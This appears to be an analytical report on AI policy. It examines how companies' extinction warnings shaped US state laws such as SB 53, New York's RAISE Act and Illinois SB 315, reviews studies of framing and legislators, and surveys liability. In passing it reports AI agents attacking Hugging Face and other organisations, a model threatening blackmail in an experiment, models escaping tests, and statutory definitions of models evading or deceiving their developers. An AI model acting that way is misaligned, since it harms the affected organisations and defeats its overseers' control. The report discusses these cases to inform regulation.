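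- a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China
- expert information, meaning neutral facts about AI with a fact sheet
- background on the think tank and a link to its website, which served as the control

Each kind of email came in two versions, one about economic and international competition and the other about ethics and social effects.

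Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there followed a link to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, though in an article for the London School of Economics they gave the figure for stories as 30%. By either figure, stories did at least as well as expert information on a highly technical subject. Emails with an ethical framing did as well as those with an economic one in both parties.

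Both gains are relative to the control group's rate, which Schiff and Schiff leave out of their summaries of the study. A 34% gain would mean about one extra office in every hundred if 3% of the control offices had engaged, and about ten if 30% had. The percentages show that the content of the emails mattered, but not how many more offices engaged because of it.

Clicks also don't show how a legislator will vote. An aide may have opened the link out of curiosity, or a legislator may have wanted to know what the other side was arguing. The control email linked only to an organisation's website, so part of the increase in clicks may simply reflect a more interesting link. A story that attracts attention can also reduce support for a policy. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) reported that narratives can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policy.

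Other researchers have come closer to measuring decisions. The political scientist Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he had briefed about 75 legislators on real bills while working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature. He randomly assigned information on particular bills and checked whether the legislators' positions on those bills changed. A similar experiment on an AI bill would show much more about the effect of a warning than counting clicks could.

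Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged more than others, perhaps because they have more staff to read email. So did offices in states that had not yet passed any AI laws. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in this, because the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need outside information most and were the hardest to reach.

### What members of Congress talked about

Legislators hear several descriptions of AI at once. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked at whether members of Congress follow the public in how they talk about it. He collected about 4.9 million public posts on Twitter (now X) that used the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Using keywords, he sorted them into three frames, and a post could fit more than one:

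- innovation, which presents AI as a source of economic growth
- competition, which presents it as a contest with other countries, chiefly China
- ethics, which covers bias, human rights, accountability and safety

He then estimated how many more posts members of Congress wrote in weeks when public posting rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized change.

| Frame | Congress's average posts per week | Extra posts when the public posted more | Increase | p-value |
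|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI posts | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong if there were none. Schiff concluded that policymakers may listen to the public only when it talks about AI in general or its economic aspects. That conclusion is probably too strong for the ethics category. Increases of 13% and 20% are not very different, and with about two congressional posts a week in each category, the estimates are too rough to show that the public had less influence on one category than on the other. The conclusion is safer for competition, where the estimated effect is close to zero.

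Schiff warned against treating any of these results as proof of cause, because the same news could prompt both the public and Congress to post. People who use the hashtag #AI are also an unusual sample of the public, and many of them presumably work in technology.

Over the three years, ethics rose from almost none of Congress's AI posts to about half, but only from 5–6% to 8% of public posts. Competition rose from almost none of Congress's posts to about a quarter. Public posts are unlikely to explain most of this change in how members of Congress described AI. Schiff suggests that on competition they may have listened to military and geopolitical experts instead. His data did not cover companies, so they can't show whether industry contributed.

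A change in how politicians talk may not lead to a change in policy. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, an earlier study of the American AI agenda, Schiff found that broad statements about ethics often failed to turn into specific proposals. The possible reasons he gave included technical difficulty, conflict with some policymakers' values, and limits on what an agency could do. Warnings about loss of control could easily meet the same problems, since a legislator who accepts them still needs a feasible measure that colleagues will support.

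### How AI became a partisan issue

At the time of the email experiment, Republicans and Democrats in state legislatures were similarly worried about AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026). When asked to choose between two views, 70% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and the rest said the risks were not too difficult to address. About two-thirds of all respondents wanted to start regulating immediately.

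Democrats and Republicans agreed much less about how to oversee AI. Formal government regulation was the first choice of 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred lighter oversight. The parties also differed over particular uses of AI. For example, 51% of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

About 2% of the legislators invited took part, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The sample included about 43 Democrats, so one respondent could change the Democratic percentages by more than two points. The large differences between the parties are therefore more reliable than the small ones.

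Jacobson and colleagues also studied how states passed some of the first American laws regulating AI. In Illinois they followed a law and its later amendment.

| State and year | Use of AI | Main problem discussed | What the law did | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Deciding who stays in jail before trial | Bias, then secrecy | Opened the tools to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Analysing videos of job interviews | Privacy and secrecy | Required notice and consent | Bipartisan |
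| Illinois, 2021 | Selecting people for interviews | Racial bias | Required reports on applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Pricing insurance | Discrimination | Required insurers to test and report | Party-line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Facial recognition | Several social and ethical harms | Paused purchases by police and schools | Bipartisan |

In Idaho, legislators changed how they described a problem to get a bill passed. Supporters first argued that software for assessing defendants could be racially biased. One opponent denied that such bias existed, and a defence lawyers' representative said the existing bail system was the more serious source of unfairness. The sponsor, a Republican, then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed its evidence. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the bill passed with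 no votes against it.

The bill may have gained votes because of the new argument, because it was weaker, or both. It no longer required proof that software was unbiased, so anyone who had objected to that requirement no longer had that reason to oppose it. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to give legislators the same bill with different arguments, which is hard to do outside an experiment. The Illinois cases have the same difficulty, because the 2021 amendment changed both the problem under discussion and what employers had to do.

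Colorado's two laws suggest that stricter rules can also get bipartisan support. The facial recognition law temporarily stopped police and schools from buying the technology, yet it won more Republican support than the insurance law, which required only testing and reporting. Jacobson and colleagues think it helped that the bill's supporters had combined policing with education, a less divisive subject. They call this "subsystem shopping", in which advocates attach a new issue to whichever policy area offers the best chance of success. But the two bills also had different opponents. Ten insurance associations testified against the insurance bill or asked for major changes, while only two witnesses opposed the facial recognition bill and six academics supported it. Republicans may have responded more to who was objecting than to how the problem was described.

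An industry can also promote an alarming account of AI when AI threatens its business. The head of a trade group for bail insurers was central to drafting Idaho's bill. His members stood to lose customers if the software led courts to release more defendants without bail.

Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so they couldn't tell whether partisan arguments had stopped other bills from passing. In their general account, a broad, unfamiliar danger can unite the parties until someone connects it to an existing dispute or proposes a strict remedy. Loss of control over AI seems to be this kind of danger, since neither party has a traditional position on it. But by 2025 even the word "safety" had become politically divisive. Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the US government renamed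 its AI Safety Institute. The parties are still far from fully divided, since Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, led the questioning of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in 2026.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of the AI companies think the subject of the warnings matters more than their wording. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, quotes the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The critics' argument is strongest when it doesn't assume anyone is insincere.

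A legislature has limited time, staff and money, so a committee that spends hours on superintelligence has fewer left for biased hiring software or fake sexual images. Rules for future systems also cost a company less today than rules for the products it already sells. If the most serious danger comes from machines that only a few engineers understand, legislators will likely turn to the companies that employ those engineers, and people whom AI has already harmed may find it harder to get a hearing. All of this could happen even if the executives believed what they said and the public remained as worried as ever about present harms.

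Some critics call AI companies' warnings about existential risk a deliberate strategy. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that tobacco companies avoided regulation by asking for more research into known harms, while AI companies avoid it by directing attention to harms that have not happened. He works for AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group concerned with automated decision-making.

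Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union's AI Act. In 2021, European Commission documents described the risks of AI as problems such as discrimination and did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence warning about extinction that Altman and Amodei had signed that May. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. Kayser-Bril says that within months she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

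This is good evidence that the warning reached a very senior policymaker, but not that it changed her position on the Act. She might have wanted lighter rules anyway, for example to help European companies compete. Kayser-Bril himself thinks executives more likely noticed the story was working than planned it together.

### What the headlines did to public concern

In the simplest version of the distraction argument, hearing about extinction makes people less worried about everything else. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and those in the second were split equally between Americans and Britons.

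Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, except for a control group, which saw none. Depending on the group, the headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, described immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or described benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

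The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. But the headlines did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI's capacity to cause immediate harms 0.18 points higher, though the evidence for this increase was weaker in the third.

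One result did suggest that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the perceived seriousness of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They repeated the measurement in the third experiment, which was larger and should probably have detected a real effect of that size. The estimated effect there was a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from no effect.

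People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Hoes summed up the findings in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

The experiments are good evidence against a quick effect on public opinion, but they don't rule out a slow one, because reading five headlines is very different from hearing about extinction for three years. The results may also be out of date, since Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiments in early 2024, long before AI agents attacked real organisations.

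More importantly, in the main results, people rated each danger separately, so they could rate all of them highly. A legislative committee has limited time and cannot hold a full hearing on every danger. Legislators could therefore neglect present harms even if they and their voters remained just as concerned about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

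Newspapers also have limited space, so editors who run a story about extinction might drop one about biased software. The experiments tested how readers respond to headlines, but not whether editors do this.

### The missing links in the distraction argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument step by step. They reconstructed it from articles and interviews, so no single critic need accept every part. The first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

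- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy discussions, in which they argue for self-regulation.
- Companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians aim their proposals at future AI.

The second premise is that if these things happen, discussing existential risk distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

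They find the causal claims weakest. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success explains that more simply than warnings of extinction do. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, were also powerful, even though they played risks down. That is a fair reply to the claim that talk of extinction gave AI executives their influence, but it doesn't answer the narrower claim that the warnings help them keep it by making their expertise seem indispensable.

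At the main hearings since 2023, AI companies' testimony has mostly concerned future models and misuse by other people, so the claim that companies steer discussion towards the future has more support than Swoboda and colleagues allow. They doubt that companies do this consistently, because Google's chief executive publicly called biased answers from Gemini "unacceptable". But companies have to respond when a current product embarrasses them, and what they choose to raise with legislators may be different. Even so, the testimony doesn't show that legislators did less about present harms as a result.

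As evidence about politicians, they cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples refute the idea that talk of extinction displaced all other concerns, but they don't show whether politicians would have done more about present harms without it. The veto is also weaker evidence than it was, because California has since required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks.

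The second premise assumes that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this is not always true and that some rules could reduce both kinds of risk. Compulsory testing, for instance, could cover both bias and dangerous abilities. They accept that there may be some trade-offs, since removing biased material from training data might help with present harms while doing little about existential risk. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in this debate, but readers can check the paper's reasoning.

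The state AI committees' reports barely mentioned catastrophic risks, so if the committees gave too little attention to bias or privacy, talk of extinction is unlikely to have been the reason. This is a small test of the argument that such talk distracts lawmakers from other harms. The argument may still be right about national governments, where executives have made most of their warnings.

To find out, researchers could compare how many hours of hearings Congress devoted to each kind of harm before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. They could also check whether agencies that enforce discrimination or consumer law lost staff as governments set up institutes to test frontier models. A fall in hearings on present harms or in agency staff would not by itself show that extinction warnings were the cause, since a new president or a budget cut could have the same effect. Work on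 present harms might also gain if a warning about extinction persuaded a government to spend more on AI oversight overall.

### A message test by campaigners

Some people who want stricter AI rules have concluded that warning about extinction is a poor way to win public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group that wants the public to press for measures against AI risks, led the work.

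The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Because they had to choose, respondents couldn't rate every message highly.

Of the six themes, messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction got a modest response. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was last or second to last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

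The scores are relative, so the test can't show that a message about jobs would lead anyone to act. The focus groups give some reason to doubt it, because people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The test also used only three messages per theme, and one badly received message considerably lowered the average for mental health. A better-written message about extinction might have done better. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the extinction theme's poor result to psychological causes such as people's reluctance to think about death, but the test did not measure those causes.

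Advocates have an obvious interest in a study of how to persuade people, but this result is somewhat more believable because it went against a message that many in their movement had relied on for years. The survey took place in October 2025, before the AI attacks and resignations of 2026 made the danger seem less abstract, so warnings about extinction might score better now.

The researchers propose to use concern about jobs and children to create "policy demand" for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, including extinction. Critics of the companies, by contrast, fear that talk of extinction will draw attention away from everyday harms. The researchers' plan depends on legislators writing rules broad enough to cover both kinds of risk. A law that kept children away from chatbot companions, for example, would do nothing to stop an AI agent from escaping a test.

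### Does it matter that a company gives the warning?

The emails to state legislators came from a think tank, and Hoes and Gilardi tested news headlines. No published experiment appears to have varied only whether an AI warning came from a company, so it is unknown how much that affects lawmakers.

Some legislators might find a developer's warning especially believable because companies don't usually call their own products dangerous, while others might dismiss it as advertising. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups worth listening to on AI policy. Both parties ranked academics second, on average, for advice on AI's ethical and social effects. A warning might therefore be more persuasive to Republicans and less persuasive to Democrats if it comes from a company, and more persuasive to both if it comes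 from a professor. But the survey covered private companies in general, and it ended before the heads of AI developers began warning Congress about catastrophe.

An experiment could send legislators the same warning from a developer, a university or a former employee, then ask their position on a specific bill. It should also vary whether the sender asks for strict rules, light rules or none, because legislators may judge a company's warning by what the company wants.

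## Where does the companies' framing appear in the law?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies invented these frameworks, as California's legislature acknowledged in its law. It is harder to show that the companies' warnings made the laws focus on catastrophe, because academics and campaigners gave legislators similar warnings. Industry's clearest effect was on what California left out of its law, including independent audits.

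### California's vetoed bill

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. According to the legislative digest on LegiPlex, the bill would also have required yearly outside audits and banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. That ban went well beyond a duty to publish, because a developer could have followed its own protocol and still broken the law.

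Wiener softened the bill in August after industry objected. TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature* reported that he replaced possible criminal penalties with civil ones and narrowed the attorney general's powers. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". OpenAI opposed it, a little over a year after Altman had suggested to the Senate that the government license powerful models.

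Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, which appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis *SB 53* (2025), he wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Yet the law he signed a year later reserves its main duties for the largest and richest developers, so his stated objection does not explain well why he accepted the second bill. A bigger difference between the bills is that the second gave nobody the power to block a model.

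### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The group reported in June 2025. Wiener drew on its recommendations for SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

The law's main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), their frameworks must describe how they set danger thresholds, reduce risks, use outside testers and protect model weights. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, which it can do in a system card. It must report critical safety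 incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law doesn't specify which capabilities are too dangerous or how strong safeguards must be. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and will then have to follow them.

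The bill changed a lot in its last two months. The July column below comes from an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and from the committee's September account of the changes.

| Provision | July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Hacking that counts | The model conducts or assists an attack | The model attacks without meaningful human oversight |
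| Revenue at which full duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Summarised to the state in confidence |
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Always a critical incident | Only if it leads to death or injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on these risks |

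Committee staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They gave no reason for the lower casualty figure, which broadens the definition.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three days after these amendments. It welcomed disclosure rules instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it said had plagued SB 1047, but it wanted developers to disclose more about their tests than the bill required. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They thought a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted at least 60 days to correct violations.

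In a letter for OpenAI that August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that national bodies could run tests that a state could not, such as those requiring security expertise. The final law makes a much smaller concession, which lets state officials accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of California's if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. Signing the European code does not exempt a developer.

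### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. Like SB 1047, that version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a near-complete rewrite based on California's law. Legislators resisted, and the two sides compromised.

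The compromise removed the release ban and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and set up an oversight office. It also requires developers to describe their safeguards "in detail", whereas California requires them to describe only their "approach". OpenAI and Anthropic said they supported the law when Hochul signed it in December 2025.

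Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes it as using "the same core regulatory template" as California's and New York's laws. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) also describes it as modelled on those two laws.

Illinois restored an audit requirement that California had dropped. From 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* found this duty in neither of the other laws. According to the law firm Akerman, the auditor will check whether a developer follows its own protocols. That is useful, but a developer with a weak framework could pass every audit.

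Tech Jacks Solutions reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 and that the trade group TechNet opposed it, but had not confirmed these positions from official statements. If the report is accurate, both developers accepted a duty that opponents had persuaded California to remove a year earlier.

By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to toughen SB 53. A month after disclosing its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face, it wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development, according to Fortune (2026). It was unclear whether the legislature had time to act before its session ended. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that OpenAI had not said whether it would do this monitoring without a legal requirement.

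### Which disasters count

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
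- commit a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York uses essentially the same definition, and Illinois follows it closely. SB 1047 had been broader in that it also covered other harms of comparable severity. The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which covers serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of casualties.

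Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to attack hospital computers. Gang members choose the targets and approve each step, and 120 patients die. The table shows whether that harm would count, and what happens if the facts change. Property damage stays below $1 billion in every version.

| Incident | SB 53, July draft | SB 53, final | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gang directs the attack and 120 people die | Yes | No | Probably |
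| The model attacks unsupervised and 60 people die | No | Yes | Probably |
| The model attacks unsupervised and 40 people die | No | No | Possibly |
| The model unfairly rejects 100,000 job applicants because of their race | No | No | Possibly |

On a plain reading, California's final definition doesn't cover the first attack, because the gang supervises the model. It does cover expert help with a biological weapon, however closely the person getting that help supervises the model. Developers had warned lawmakers about people using AI for large cyberattacks as well as for weapons, so the law covers less hacking than they warned about.

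California also excludes harm from information that is publicly available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This is a version of the marginal-risk argument, which the working group had recommended. A developer can point to textbooks or search engines as the alternative source, but not to a rival's chatbot. For this purpose, the legislature rejected the comparison with competitors that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote into their own frameworks.

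The attack on Hugging Face shows how much the casualty threshold matters, because no account of the attack describes deaths or anything near $1 billion in damage. Without such harm, California requires a report only if a model deceives its developer to get round controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in doing so demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer could dispute whether each of those conditions was met. The monitoring that OpenAI requested in August would have covered break-ins more directly.

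### The European rules

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk starting at a tenth of California's computing threshold. Regulators can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or having at least 10,000 registered business users. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

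The code of practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Like the American laws, it relies on a safety framework that each company writes for itself. Lehane told Newsom that the code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California", and that OpenAI intended to sign it. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the Act.

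The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Fortune (2025) reported that experts including Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, considered California's penalties weak by comparison.

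OpenAI's proposal to Newsom would still have left the company subject to regulation, since the European rules carry heavier penalties than California's. But California would have depended on European or federal officials to protect its residents.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for systemic risk. European negotiators added such rules in 2023, after developers had begun to warn about extinction. The warnings may have contributed to this, but the arrival of ChatGPT could explain it on its own. Researchers would need to compare the companies' submissions with successive drafts of the later code to find out how much the companies shaped it.

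### How much came from the companies?

In the table, "documented" means lawmakers or official records identify the cause. "Plausible" means the timing and content fit, but something else could explain the result. "Unsupported" means there is no good evidence for the claim here.

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| California based its main duty on the companies' own frameworks | Documented |
| Opponents' objections led California to drop audits and cut penalties | Documented |
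| New York's final version and Illinois's law borrowed from California's | Documented |
| Developers' warnings led the states to concentrate on catastrophe | Plausible |
| Developers' warnings led the EU to add systemic-risk rules | Plausible |
| Lobbying led New York to drop its release ban | Plausible |
| OpenAI's letter led California to accept federal incident rules | Plausible |
| Companies chose the figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Unsupported |

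California's legislature declared in SB 53 that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough. The campaign groups that sponsored the bill used the same fact to reassure legislators. In a letter quoted in California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), they called the bill's requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

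Basing California's SB 53 on company practice limits what the law can achieve. Shortly before it took effect in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that the law would stop developers from "quietly" abandoning their commitments. But Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, then openly weakened that policy in February. A developer can apparently withdraw its most demanding promise without breaking the law if the promise was never in its compliance framework or if the developer publishes its reasons.

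Legislators knew about the companies' warnings, and committee staff and the sponsors used them to argue for a law. Committee staff cited both Anthropic's report that a model had threatened blackmail in an experiment and the 2023 statement on extinction that company leaders had signed. The sponsors told senators that "large AI developers themselves warn that their AI systems could pose serious risks".

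But staff also had other evidence. They described an exercise at MIT in which students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and an experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system so that it generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours. They also relied on an international report by nearly 100 experts. Legislators could have reached a similar definition from this material without hearing from Altman or Amodei.

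California also did not copy the companies' numbers. Its law sets the bar for severe harm at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's framework sets it far higher. Anthropic's draft bill for Congress later used California's two figures, so in that case the company seems to have followed the legislature.

Disagreements between the academics and the industry are a better test of who had influence. The working group had emphasised independent evaluation, and the audit requirement reflected that advice, but the legislature removed the requirement after opponents objected. The working group and the business groups both had doubts about thresholds based on a developer's size, but the legislature used one anyway. Raising the revenue threshold did not help OpenAI or Anthropic, whose revenues were well above it. Industry opposition mattered a lot, but the final bill was not simply what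 the largest developers wanted.

Academic advice is also not fully independent of company influence. Anthropic observed that many of the working group's recommendations already reflected industry practices such as its own, so the group may have carried company ideas into the law. Cuéllar has since agreed to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. This is no evidence that he favoured the company in 2025, and Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, which Anthropic came to support after it was amended.

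The computing threshold more likely came from government. Wiener said SB 1047 drew heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had already used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Earlier that year, OpenAI had suggested regulating projects above some level of computing power, so companies may have helped popularise the general idea. Anthropic called California's figure only "an acceptable starting point".

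### Laws that the warnings don't explain

Illinois passed its law on AI analysis of job interviews in 2019, four years before Altman and Amodei testified to the Senate. The harms that concerned its legislators would not count as catastrophes under the new laws.

Harm to children also often falls outside SB 53. If a chatbot contributed to the suicides of 60 teenagers in separate conversations, the law would not treat the deaths as a single incident. California's legislature addressed children's use of companion chatbots in another bill, SB 1119, which OpenAI urged Newsom to support. OpenAI's letter, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), presented the bill as building on youth safety measures that the company had long promoted. Companies may therefore influence child-safety law as well, but more through their product rules than their predictions of disaster.

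The federal response in September 2026 is evidence against a simple link between warnings and laws. Developers' public warnings were at their strongest that month, but President Trump dismissed such fears and settled for the voluntary accord. California and New York had enacted their laws in 2025, a few months after Altman urged senators not to slow the industry down. Earlier warnings could still have had a delayed effect, since Wiener introduced SB 1047 within a year of the 2023 hearings. Party politics doesn't fully explain the difference between the federal and state responses, because the Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

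## Who is held responsible when an AI system causes harm?

American law has not yet settled who is responsible when an AI system causes harm, and courts are applying old rules to chatbots and AI agents case by case. Liability can fall on the developer, the business that deployed the model, the user, or several of them. The result depends partly on which rule applies and how the lawyers describe what went wrong. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the merits of the best-known case, *Raine v. OpenAI*.

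### Descriptions that point to someone

A description of a risk usually implies who should deal with it.

| Description | Who it points to | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "Misuse" | The user | Ban or prosecute the user |
| "Unsafe deployment" | The deployer, the organisation that put the model to use | Closer supervision of that use |
| "Defective design" | The developer | A redesign, a recall or damages |
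| "A race nobody can leave" | Governments | Rules or treaties that bind every developer |

All four can be true of one event. A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write convincing scam messages has misused it, but the developer may also have given it weak safeguards. Google's witness in New York repeated the company's principle that what is illegal without AI is still illegal with it. That principle deals only with the fraudster.

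Describing AI development as a race is least useful to someone who has already been harmed, because people can rarely sue a government for failing to regulate. It also gives a developer little defence, because a court held in the 1932 tugboat case that a company can be negligent even if its competitors take the same risks.

### What a claimant must prove

De and colleagues found that developers use their websites to spread responsibility among many parties. A claimant has to choose particular defendants and prove a case against each, usually under one of three kinds of legal rule.

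To prove **negligence**, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm, and so caused damage of a kind the law compensates. A developer that tested its model properly can win even if the model caused harm.

Under **strict liability**, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. American courts traditionally apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, where the claimant only has to show that the activity's characteristic danger caused the harm. The law professor Ryan Calo said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful.

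Under **product liability**, the claimant must prove that the thing is legally a product, that it was defective when it left the seller, and that the defect caused the harm. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists claims over faulty manufacturing, faulty design and inadequate warnings. Design claims can be close to negligence, even though product liability is often called strict, because many states require proof that a reasonable, safer design was available. California also lets claimants argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

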